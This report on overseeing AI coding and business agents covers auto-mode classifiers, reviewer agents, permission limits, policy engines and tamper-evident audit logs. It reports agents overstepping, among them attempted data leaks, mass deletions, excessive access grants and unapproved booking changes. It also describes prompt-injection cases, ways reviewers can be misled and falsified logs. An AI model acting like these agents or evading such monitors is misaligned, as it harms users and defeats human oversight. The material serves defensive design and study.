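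Manual approval requires someone to be present. If a deployer runs auto mode unattended with nothing connected to answer prompts, blocked actions do not run, but the agent keeps working even after reaching the threshold. People may not learn of the problem until they read the results, so an important overnight job needs its own escalation path. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

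When one agent delegates work to another, the second receives the assignment as if a user had written it, so an unauthorised task can look authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the handover, each action the second agent takes, and its final report. If the classifier flags the report, the first agent still receives it, with a warning attached.

### Three actions that auto mode stopped

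Anthropic makes auto mode the default for its own staff, and Anthropic has described three actions that the classifier prevented:

- **A data leak.** An upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- **Mass deletion.** During a long session, the agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, which are units of running software, and queued deletions that would have torn down hundreds of processors in the middle of training jobs.
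- **Excessive access.** A user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

In each case the agent then found a safer route or consulted the user. In the leak and the excessive access, the agent was pursuing a legitimate task but chose a means that went far beyond it, which is why the user's request matters so much in the classifier's decision.

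Anthropic selected these examples, so they do not show how often auto mode succeeds. It also made a broader comparison of sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A model judged that 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The difference is encouraging but may not be due to auto mode, since people may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

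### Cursor's and OpenAI's reviewers

Cursor, the coding tool involved in the PocketOS deletion, has since made a similar reviewer the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewer can open files before deciding. A command to run a script may look harmless until the reviewer reads the script. Reading files gives the reviewer more evidence than Claude Code's classifier has, but may also expose it to text that an attacker has planted.

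To test the reviewer, Cursor labelled 6,122 actions from its developers' sessions and added invented cases of serious harm. It also ran cases through the reviewer repeatedly. If the reviewer allowed an action six times and blocked it four, the instructions were usually too vague and needed rewriting.

Allow rules and sandboxes, which are restricted environments for running commands, already cover most of what Cursor's agents do. The reviewer blocks about 4 per cent of the actions that reach it. The agent can often continue after a block, and about 7 per cent of chats are interrupted at least once. Some enterprise customers had previously seen roughly 40 per cent of actions blocked. Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions the reviewer lets through, so their figures are evidence that it rarely interrupts work, but not that it is safe.

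OpenAI's version relies more on the sandbox. Codex works freely inside it and must ask permission to do anything outside it, such as reaching a blocked website. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a second Codex agent answers those requests in place of the user, and the sandbox's limits stay the same. This reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. Anthropic withholds both the messages and the tool results from its reviewer.

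Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times.

After a denial, Codex must find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the request goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse again if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial. When too many routine actions need review, OpenAI advises adjusting the sandbox first, rather than teaching the reviewer to approve them.

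### From preview to default

Anthropic took six months to move auto mode from a preview to the default on every plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on 24 March for customers on the Team plan and advised using it in isolated environments. Anthropic added the individual Pro plan in May. In June it let customers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds opt in, and on 10 July it made auto mode generally available.

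Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. Enterprise customers still had to opt in until 28 September, when Anthropic extended the default to every plan and cloud provider.

Enterprise users of the current version therefore start in auto mode when they open Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor, unless they or their administrators have chosen another mode. Administrators can also disable auto mode for the whole organisation. Manual mode is still the default for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, and for unattended runs. In an unattended run, Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless the deployer has arranged a way to grant it.

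In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email enterprise administrators before making the change for their organisations.

### Shared errors and commercial interests

A reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent it reviews. Claude Code's classifier is a Claude model, and the Codex reviewer is an OpenAI model. Anthropic's study of its classifier's misses gives some support to this concern. In most of the misses studied, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it took a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission for a force-push. The agent had probably misinterpreted the request in the same way.

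But the agent and the classifier make only some of the same mistakes. The 52 test cases all came from sessions in which the agent had already overstepped, and the classifier blocked 83 per cent of them. Trębacz and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to separate roles, because an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. The evidence is still thin, because the sample is small and includes only oversteps that an employee or a later check noticed. It would not include a mistake that the agent, the classifier and the staff all missed.

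OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead its reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees, and warn that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never checks.

Another objection is that the companies publishing these results sell the agents. Anthropic reports that team and enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25 per cent more code changes, but keen users may have adopted it first. Anthropic also designed the comparisons with manual review and commissioned the outside firms that attacked the classifier.

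Anthropic published the 17 per cent miss rate and conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. These admissions make its account of the weaknesses more credible, but they don't show that auto mode is better than human review. OpenAI has published its reviewer's code, which makes independent testing easier. Deployers can also test a reviewer themselves by giving it a month of past actions, including known mistakes, and counting how many of the mistakes it stops.

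When Anthropic announced auto mode as the new default, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Deployers can do this and keep using auto mode by writing an ask rule, which forces a prompt before a chosen command. But the rule has to match the command as the agent writes it. Anthropic warns that a rule for commands beginning "git push" misses the same operation when the agent puts an option between the two words, and it suggests adding a check that inspects the full text of the command.

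## The case for fixed limits on what an agent may do

Software outside the agent should make the worst actions impossible. Agents, automated reviewers and tired people all make mistakes, so none of them should be a company's last safeguard against a disaster. Security engineers prefer limits that hold however the agent words a command. For example, a server rejects a push if the agent's account lacks permission.

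### Why the last barrier belongs outside the agent

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats a model's output as a request to act and never as authorisation. It accepts that training makes models propose fewer unauthorised actions. But the remaining failures matter more when an agent makes a payment than when it writes a paragraph, because an attacker can keep trying. An attack that works 2 per cent of the time has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts.

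Written instructions are still useful. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes a system that puts its rules in the prompt so that the agent can plan around them. The system also intercepts each tool call and blocks any call that breaks a rule before the tool runs.

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that would rule out most agents that handle money. But risk depends partly on an agent's limits, so one that can refund at most $200 to the original card is a much smaller risk than one with full control of the payment account.

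The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reports a case from August 2026 in which an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The user had approved neither change. If the booking system had let the assistant change only its own user's bookings, the assistant could not have removed the other customer, whatever it tried.

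### The limits and what each one prevents

Each agent needs its own identity, an account separate from those of its users and other agents. If five agents share one key, the payment system cannot identify which one issued a refund, and staff cannot disable one without stopping the other four. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports the same advice from security leaders at that year's conference. The six agencies recommend keeping a register of agents and having systems refuse any agent or key that is not on it. Someone also has to keep the register up to date. Surapani and colleagues warn that an agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email or payments without a change to its own code, and would require a new approval when that happens.

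The agent's credentials should follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the access its task needs. A refund token, for example, might work for one order and expire after ten minutes, making it useless to anyone who found it the next day. The token the PocketOS agent found gave access to the whole account. To issue narrow tokens, a deployer can first have the agent prove which program it is, using an identity that grants no business permissions. A separate service then checks the proposed action and issues a credential for that action alone. The usual alternative is a password, but McDaniel, a speaker quoted in SC Media's *Black Hat*, says that "nothing that's not human should have a password."

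Separating test and production systems limits the damage from an agent's wrong guess. An agent that works in the test environment should hold no production credentials, and production should reject connections from the test environment. If the agent then deletes the wrong volume, it destroys only test data. One production token left in a test file is enough to defeat this separation, so deployers need to find stray credentials before the agent does. The six agencies would also deny agents write access to the logs, so that an agent cannot erase evidence of its mistakes.

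Spending caps limit the loss from any one decision, and rate caps limit how quickly losses accumulate. *Governed MCP* (2026) includes a rate limit to stop agents from flooding a tool with calls or repeating the same call in a loop. An agent whose only limit is a $200 cap per refund could pay out $20,000 a minute at 100 calls a minute, so it also needs a cap on its daily total.

Restricted network access lets the agent contact only addresses on an approved list. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a research review, justifies this limit by noting that most changes an agent can make to the outside world require an outgoing request. A network limit can stop an agent from uploading a customer file to an unknown website. It is weaker against misuse of an approved service, because software that monitors outgoing data cannot assess encrypted traffic to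 a permitted destination (*Attestation is All You Need*, 2026).

For deletions and payments, a two-party rule requires one party to propose the action and another to release it. The six agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. A second agent running on the same model may repeat the first one's error. The agencies would also forbid agents to change their own permissions, since otherwise an agent could give itself the power to release the actions it proposes. Human approval also has to be hard to fake. ISACA's *RSA 2026* (2026) describes an emerging practice in which a person approves financial transfers and software releases with a cryptographic signature. If only that person's device holds the signing key, the agent cannot forge the approval.

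### What goes wrong with borrowed access

The quickest way to set up an agent is to let it log in as the employee it works for. It can then do everything that employee can. A finance director's agent may only need to summarise invoices, but with the director's login it can also approve them.

Surapani and colleagues trace how an outsider could trigger a payment the user never requested. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains an instruction to make a payment, which is known as prompt injection. The agent passes the task to a second agent that handles finance, but does not pass on the read-only restriction. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. Engineers call this a confused deputy, a program that someone else induces to use its legitimate powers.

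Giving the agent its own account doesn't solve the problem if that account has too many permissions. The six agencies describe an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file. An employee outside the IT department asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its account allows it to, even though the employee isn't permitted to delete them.

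Brauchler (2025), in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, recommends routing every operation through the requesting user's own session. The update agent could then do nothing that the employee could not. This still leaves the finance director's agent with far too much power, so the limits have to apply together:

*what the agent may do* = *what the user may do* ∩ *what the agent's role permits* ∩ *what the task needs*

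The symbol ∩ means that an action must fall within all three sets. The director may approve payments, but the agent's role and the task cover only reading invoices, so the agent may not approve a payment.

Authority should also narrow each time one agent hands work to another. In another example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, up to $1,500, and a booking agent finds one for $847. The payment service should refuse a charge above $1,500, a ticket to another city, or any charge after the user cancels. Current access tokens can carry an amount limit, but the review found no standard way to carry the user's original instruction through the chain or to withdraw the authority partway through. In Amazon's Bedrock Agents, one agent calls another under the permissions of its own role, not under a reduced set of the user's permissions.

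### How a policy engine works

An access token can permit refunds in general but usually cannot express the conditions that make a particular refund acceptable. Those conditions can go in a policy engine, a program that checks each tool call against written rules before the call runs.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a gateway between agents and their tools. For each call, the gateway sends the policy engine the agent's identity, the user's identity, the tool, the details of the request and information about the session. The engine applies the rules and returns a decision, which the gateway enforces. The details of the request matter because the same tool can be harmless or destructive. For example, a command that changes how many copies of a program are running is usually routine, but setting the number to zero takes the service offline.

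The gateway should check permissions on every call. The six agencies warn that if software checks them only when the agent starts, an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer valid.

A rule for a refund agent with a $200 cap might read:

> The agent may refund only an order placed by the customer in the open ticket, and only to the card that paid for it. Refunds on an order may never exceed what the customer paid. If they would total $200 or less, allow the refund; if more, hold it for a support manager. Block everything else.

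| Request | Facts from the payment system | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $40 for a duplicate charge | Right customer, original card, no earlier refunds | Allow |
| Refund $150 to a new card named in an email | A different card paid for the order | Block |
| Refund $320 for a faulty coffee machine | Right customer, original card, but the total exceeds $200 | Hold for a support manager |

The rule counts all refunds on the order because the agent could otherwise split $320 into two payments of $160. The engine also has to reserve each amount when it approves the refund. If two requests for $160 arrive together and the engine checks both before recording either, both will pass. The order details, like the evidence in an approval request, must come from the original system. If the payment system does not respond, the engine should block the refund.

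The engine still cannot determine whether the coffee machine is faulty. If a customer lies, the agent can wrongly refund up to $200 on that order, and the deployer has in effect accepted that loss to avoid reviewing small refunds.

Where a check takes place affects what it can catch. Surapani and colleagues note that a check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass, while a check at the service is hard to bypass but often receives only a credential. In their example, a user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to email the user's salary details to an outside address. A check within the agent's software can refuse both the salary lookup and the email because the task covers only reading the calendar, without having to recognise the invitation as an attack. The email service receives a valid token and an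 outside address, so it has to either refuse all outside email or let this message through. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in both places.

### The Aegis test

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source gate that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. It works with 14 agent frameworks, which are software kits for building agents. The gate intercepts each call and extracts all the text, including text nested up to 32 layers deep in the request. It then searches the text for 22 patterns associated with attacks, such as malicious database commands and theft of password files, and applies the deployer's own policies. Depending on the result, it allows the call, blocks it or holds it for up to five minutes while a person decides. It also keeps signed records of its decisions.

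In tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2 per cent). Over 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay.

The speed result is the most convincing, although Yuan and colleagues measured it on a local installation, and a gate across a network would be slower. The attack result shows that the gate works as designed on known techniques, but not what share of real attacks Aegis would stop. Yuan and colleagues drew the 48 attacks from published techniques, which a pattern list is most likely to cover, and they acknowledge that the gate may miss new variants. Even with a random sample of 48 attacks, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about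 6 per cent.

Other studies suggest that results depend heavily on the test. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a similar gate with 170 rules, which reached the right verdict in 95.0 per cent of 300 scenarios. *Governed MCP* cites a test in which a pattern filter alone caught about 13 of 50 adversarial prompts. The tests differ too much to rank the three systems, but the last result suggests that pattern matching alone can miss many attacks.

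The false-alarm rate also depends on what the agent does. All six false alarms came from legitimate database searches that used "or" between conditions, which resembles a common attack. An agent that mostly searches databases could trigger many more, and one that only sends email might trigger none. At 1.2 per cent, a company making 10,000 calls a day would have 120 false alarms a day. Yuan and colleagues suggest exceptions for particular tools.

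Attack tests reveal little about honest mistakes. A $40 refund to the wrong customer contains no malicious code, so only a written policy like the refund rule could stop it. Aegis also checks only calls that pass through its software. If an agent runs a script that contacts a service directly, it checks the command that starts the script but not the requests the script makes.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites the same figures as evidence that checks before execution are practical. The two papers share authors, so this is not an independent replication, and *Auditable Agents* itself calls for independent tests. It also notes that its evidence comes only from open-source systems and covers only rules that a machine can check. A machine cannot yet check a rule such as "Do not reveal anything that could identify the customer."

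### Cases that nobody foresaw

Security engineers argue that fixed limits don't require a rule for every harmful action, which critics say nobody could write. The refund rule lists what the agent may do and blocks everything else, so it stops schemes its author never imagined, such as paying refunds in gift cards.

The problem then is that the rule blocks useful actions its author did not foresee. For example, a customer whose card has expired may be entitled to a refund by bank transfer, which the rule doesn't allow. A deployer can have the agent refer such cases to a person, as the six agencies recommend for uncertain situations, or use a model to judge what the rules don't settle, as *AgentTrust* does. The deployer should not let the model override the outer limits, because a $200 cap that a model could waive would be only as reliable as the model.

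Some systems learn what is normal instead of relying only on written rules. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes Agent-Sentry, which compares an agent's actions with those from earlier runs and sends ambiguous cases to a language model. In two benchmarks, it stopped 94.3 per cent of otherwise successful prompt injections and let 95.1 per cent of harmless runs through. It therefore blocked about one harmless run in twenty, which would be a serious problem in a busy customer-service department, and missed about one injection in eighteen, which is too many for a system that can empty a bank account.

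### Permitted actions with a forbidden result

Like step-by-step approval, rules that apply to each call separately may let an agent read salaries and then email them. *ToolGuardian* (2026) addresses this with rules that cover combinations of tools. It also examines how a tool behaves and what its code does, because the tool's description may omit a side effect.

Another approach is to track where an agent's information came from. The software can block an agent from sending anything outside the company once it has read confidential records, and require someone to reauthorise any changes once it has read text from a stranger. This works for an agent that occasionally reads a web page, but a support agent reads strangers' emails all day and would need permission for every reply.

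The problem is harder when the actions are spread over several agents. *Attestation is All You Need* tested defences on four attacks, some of which involved agents acting together. Monitoring each agent separately caught none of them. Network monitoring, file auditing and strict sandboxing each caught two, and a different system also named Aegis, which compared activity across agents, caught all four. Four attacks are far too few to estimate a detection rate, but separate monitoring would be expected to miss attacks in which each agent's behaviour looks normal by itself.

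No current system fully overcomes this objection. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of controls and found that each at best partly limited what an agent can learn by combining permitted sources. An assistant with access to a calendar, locations, emails and contacts might work out that two executives are negotiating a merger, even if no single source reveals it. The safest available remedy, though crude, is to avoid giving the same agent access to all of them.

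### Limits that staff work around

Tight limits can also make a company less safe. An employee whose official agent keeps failing may connect an unofficial one through a personal login, leaving the company with no limits on that agent and no record that it is running. Surapani and colleagues argue that heavy governance leads to this kind of hidden use, but they do not measure how often it happens. The closest evidence is the broad permissions that Claude Code and Codex users gave their agents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that making agents more secure can make them less usable.

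Deployers can discourage employees from sharing their own passwords with agents by making the approved route easier. Registering an agent could, for example, take five minutes and provide narrow credentials automatically. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, helps by letting an agent start with little access and request more when an operation needs it. Company systems should also reject unregistered agents, although they may not recognise one that logs in as an employee.

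Limits need adjusting too. If managers approve nearly every refund between $200 and $250, the cap may be too low. Before raising it, the deployer should check a sample of those refunds to see whether they were justified.

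## The case for complete and trustworthy records

To judge whether last month's $220 refunds were justified, a manager needs each customer's complaint, the order details the agent received, the rule that held the refund and the name of whoever released it. Supporters of record-keeping argue that every other control depends on evidence like this. Without it, a deployer can't tell whether its approvers catch mistakes, how many mistakes its automated reviewer misses, or whether its caps are too low.

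Nian and colleagues go further in *Auditable Agents*, claiming that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". A system is accountable, in their sense, if someone can determine whether it followed a policy and who was responsible if it did not. It is auditable if it produces, keeps and discloses enough trustworthy evidence to make that possible. Auditing means reconstructing events from that evidence and judging them. A company with complete payment records is auditable even in a year when nobody audits it.

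These definitions make the claim nearly true by definition, but it does not hold for every ordinary sense of "accountable". For example, a shop can compensate a customer for an agent's mistake without knowing how it happened. But the shop needs records to find out whether to fix the model, the instructions, a tool or the approval process, and to defend itself against a false complaint.

### How an audit record differs from a debugging log

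Most developers already log their agents' activity to find faults. These debugging logs are for engineers who trust one another, and the company that writes them can usually edit or delete them. But an audit record may have to convince a customer, regulator or court that doesn't trust the company. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) argues that the common tools for tracing agents assume a cooperative operator, and that their records would be weak evidence in a dispute with that operator.

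A debugging log may contain thousands of lines about response times and nothing about who approved an action. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a prompt injection in a synthetic log and searched for the safety rule that had evaluated the harmful action. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of structured records, which had a separate field for the rule, returned only the relevant match. The researchers wrote both the incident and the queries, and compared their system with plain text rather than a mature logging product, so the gap would probably be smaller in practice.

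### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues set five conditions that a system must meet before an audit can reach a defensible verdict.

| Condition | Question it answers | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary fields that survive for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that the record covers; amount of activity missing |
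| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | Share of rules that the record can decide; time from a violation until the record reveals it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a full responsibility chain; average length of chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Strength of protection against changes; time needed to verify it |

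The measures come in pairs because a serious gap may not show in one number alone. Suppose a log lists every database query an agent made but omits the search terms and results. It covers 100 per cent of the actions, but an auditor can't reconstruct any of them. A log that covers nine of ten phases may be missing one step or a thousand.

Lifecycle coverage, meaning a record of every phase of an action, is easy to overlook. An agent that sends a harmless email may have first tried to send a different one, been blocked and rewritten it. An auditor who sees only the final email can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or kept trying until something got past the rule. If the record shows no approval phase, the auditor also can't tell whether nobody approved the action or nobody recorded the approval. Marking the start and end of each phase might resolve this, but Nian and colleagues treat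 the problem as open.

A responsibility chain is the sequence of people, agents and tools that requested, authorised and carried out an action. If one agent asks another to look up a customer and the second uses an outside tool, a record of only the second agent's call leaves out the person and the agent that started the work.

Deployers have to set their own pass marks for these measures, and Nian and colleagues give no guidance on this. A company could reasonably require complete records for payments and tolerate gaps in the records of draft emails.

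The evidence that current agents fall short of the five conditions is mixed. Nian and colleagues cite a scan that found 617 security weaknesses in six open-source agent projects, but a project can have poor security and good logs. A later version of the same scanner examined OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and classified 615 of its own 680 findings as likely false positives. Nian and colleagues have not yet fully audited a deployed system against all five conditions. Their framework is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement of how agents perform.

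### How one missing field can make a rule uncheckable

Suppose a company requires someone other than the requester to approve every email that carries an attachment to an outside address. To check an email against this rule, an auditor needs the recipient, the attachment, the requester, the approver, and the times of approval and sending. The company's log has all of these except the approver, because it records each approval only as "approved: yes" and a time.

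Even if the log of 10,000 emails is otherwise perfect, the auditor can't confirm that any of them complied, because the log doesn't show whether the requester approved them. Logging more emails in the same format won't add that information.

Nian and colleagues state this as a general result. Let *F*(π) be the set of fields that a rule π requires, and let *R* be all the fields that the auditor can recover from the relevant records together. The record can decide the rule only if

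*F*(π) ⊆ *R*

which means that every required field appears somewhere in the records. The approver is in *F*(π) but not in *R*, so the condition fails and the verdict is "undecidable", rather than "comply" or "violate". Because *R* combines all the records, another system can fill the gap. If the company's login server recorded who opened the approval screen, the auditor may be able to match the two.

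The definition is stricter than it needs to be. If the log shows that the email was approved an hour after it went out, the agent broke the rule no matter who approved it. A field can also be present but useless, like the approver "admin" in Cloudflare's sample screen.

Organizations should write the rules first and derive the log's fields from them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds a check that the record is complete when the software seals it. By then the email has gone, so the software should also confirm before sending it that the fields already needed, including the approver, are present.

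*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) extends the idea from single actions to companies' promises to customers, such as "a person approves every external email". Before anyone opens the records, the company and its auditor should agree on the exact version of the policy, the actions and dates it covers, which records will determine the result, who writes each one, and how to reach a verdict.

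Zhao and colleagues work through an invented case in which a firm claims that its authorisation server, which issues permissions, approved every external email its agent sent in March. The agent sent one of these emails after a user clicked "confirm" in a chat window, but the server's log shows no approval for it. If the log is complete, this email alone disproves the claim. The verdict on another email is undecidable because the firm has lost the log for the relevant hour, which may have contained an approval. Proving the claim is much harder than disproving it, because the auditor would have to match every external email in March to an approval and also establish that no email was missing from the records.

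### A complete record of one email

Bindschaedler and colleagues group the contents of a record under eight headings: the action the model proposed, the rules it was checked against, any human approval, what actually ran, its effects, and the origins of the information, the software and the delegated authority. The following invented record covers the same headings, for a case in which an account manager has asked an agent to send a customer a renewal quote.

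| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action and trace numbers | Email 0417, part of task 88 |
| Agent | Renewals agent 2.4, using its own account |
| Requester | Priya Shah, account manager |
| Request | "Send Hartwell its renewal quote," received at 14:03 on 6 October 2026 |
| Versions | Model build of 14 September; instruction file 31; email tool 5.2 |
| Inputs | Hartwell's customer record and the October price list, each with a fingerprint of the version used |
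| Blocked first attempt | 14:05: email to buyer@hartwell.example with the attachment all-customers.xlsx |
| Rule applied | Rule E-7, version 3: outside emails may contain only the recipient's data, and a second person must approve attachments |
| Approval | 14:09: Tom Reid, sales manager, approved this recipient and the attachment hartwell-quote.pdf |
| Tool call that ran | 14:10: send to buyer@hartwell.example, with the full message and the attachment's fingerprint |
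| Result | 14:10: the mail gateway accepted the email, and its own fingerprint of the attachment matches |

The fingerprints are hashes, short codes that a program calculates from a file. If the file changes, its hash changes too. The hashes let an auditor confirm that Tom Reid approved the same quote that Hartwell received. If his approval had covered only "an email to Hartwell", the agent could have swapped the attachment afterwards.

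The version numbers matter because a company may change the model or its instructions several times between an email and a complaint about it. Without them, an engineer could spend days testing the current agent for a fault that only an older version had.

The timing of entries also matters. If the software records an action only after it succeeds, a crash partway through may leave no record of an email that was sent. An audit-trail design in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) therefore has the software write one entry before each action, another afterwards, and one if an error occurs.

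### Following work from one agent to another

In the Hartwell example, the renewals agent might ask a pricing agent for the quote, and the pricing agent might query a database. If each keeps its own log, an auditor has to guess which of the day's database queries were made for this email.

Tracing records how the steps of a task are connected, so an auditor doesn't have to guess. The software gives the whole task one number, which every agent and tool copies into its records. Each record also includes the step's own number and the number of the step that caused it. An auditor can start from the database query and follow the numbers back through the pricing agent and the renewals agent to Priya Shah's request.

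Bindschaedler and colleagues also store the hash of the parent record and the authority that the first agent passed on. The hash lets an auditor detect a later change to the parent record, and the authority shows whether the pricing agent was allowed to read the database for this purpose. When the two agents belong to different companies, the researchers recommend a signed token that states the limits of the delegated authority. Without it, either company could deny that it requested or agreed to the action.

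OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing software, records each step as a "span". According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, agent tools built on spans capture prompts, tool calls and the flow of a run. They are a good basis for linking steps, but a deployer still has to add approvals, rule versions and protection against changes. Even newer identity standards leave gaps. Zhao and colleagues examined a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft's minimum audit fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A log that met this minimum could show that an agent had sent an email but not whether it went to a customer or a competitor.

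A trace also shows which step called which, but not necessarily what a step relied on. If the pricing agent read two price lists and used the wrong one, both lists appear in the trace, and an auditor has to infer which one the agent used.

### How hash chains reveal changes

An employee who approved a bad email may want to remove their name from the record. A hash chain makes that visible by building each record's fingerprint partly from the one before it. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) gives the formula:

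*h*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ ∥ *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *r*ᵢ is the record, *H* is the hash function, ∥ means "joined to", and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. Take three records from the Hartwell email:

- *r*₁: the software blocks the first attempt, giving *h*₁ = *H*(*r*₁ ∥ *h*₀)
- *r*₂: Tom Reid approves the second, giving *h*₂ = *H*(*r*₂ ∥ *h*₁)
- *r*₃: the agent sends the email, giving *h*₃ = *H*(*r*₃ ∥ *h*₂)

If Reid later replaces his name in *r*₂ with a colleague's, the altered record no longer produces *h*₂, and anyone who recalculates the chain finds the mismatch. If he also replaces *h*₂, the mismatch moves to *h*₃. Deleting *r*₂ or swapping two records also causes a mismatch.

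But the formula is public, so if Reid can write to the whole log, he can recalculate both *h*₂ and *h*₃, and the false chain will verify. He can also delete *r*₃ and its hash undetected, because the remaining two records still form a valid chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten places in a 10,000-record log. Checking the chain revealed the changes at every place except the last record, which has no successor.

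A secret key prevents outsiders from rebuilding the chain. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) uses a hash that nobody can calculate without the key, and its software detected all 500 attempts at tampering in a test of five methods. The mathematics predicts this result as long as the attacker does not have the key. A digital signature, made with a private key, has the further advantage that anyone with the matching public key can check it without being able to forge one.

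Neither method stops the key holder from tampering, since a deployer that signs its own log can alter it and sign it again. Nian and colleagues grade records, from weakest to strongest, as unprotected, append-only, hash-chained or signed. Their top grade can therefore overstate how trustworthy a record is when the deployer is a party to the dispute. They do warn that signing an old log doesn't show whether it was changed before it was signed.

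Outside anchoring addresses this by storing the latest hash where the deployer can't alter it. A company might send *h*₃ to its external auditor every night, or use a trusted timestamp service or a public log. If the company rewrites an earlier record, the chain will no longer lead to the hash the auditor holds. The service has to be independent of the company. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log under the operator's control still requires others to trust the operator.

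Bindschaedler and colleagues anchor their records on a public blockchain. Their software combines 100 records at a time into a single hash using a Merkle tree, which hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value remains. An auditor can then confirm that a record belongs to the batch by checking about seven hashes instead of 100. Few deployers need the blockchain. The researchers consider a hash chain on write-once storage enough for internal audits, and see the case for a public chain mainly when two companies have not agreed on a neutral third party.

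| Tampering | Hash chain | Signed chain | Signed and anchored chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing, deleting or swapping earlier records | Reveals it | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| Rebuilding the chain without the signing key | Misses it | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| Rebuilding the chain with the signing key | Misses it | Misses it | Reveals it for anchored records |
| Deleting the most recent records | Misses it | Misses it | Reveals it for anchored records |
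| Showing two people different histories | Misses it | Misses it | Reveals it for anchored records |
| Leaving out an action or recording a false one | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

### Records that were false or incomplete from the start

The last row of the table describes the most serious limit. A chain protects whatever the software wrote, including false entries, and it can't reveal an event that the software never recorded, because the omission breaks no link.

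In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a coding agent called aider. They added a hash chain to the agent's log and altered the harness, the program that runs the model and writes the log. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 false records passed the hash-chain check.

Logs can also omit information when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of 28 logs from one set of runs lacked tool calls that the model had made. Across all 365 unaltered logs, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent. The problem may therefore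 be uncommon in other agents, but a reader can't detect it from an affected log alone.

Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered logs. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs. Of the three AI models they tested, the one that best distinguished altered copies from originals flagged 49 per cent of the altered copies and 5 per cent of the originals. Another flagged 85 per cent of the altered copies but also 42 per cent of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37 per cent of the altered copies and 10 per cent of the originals.

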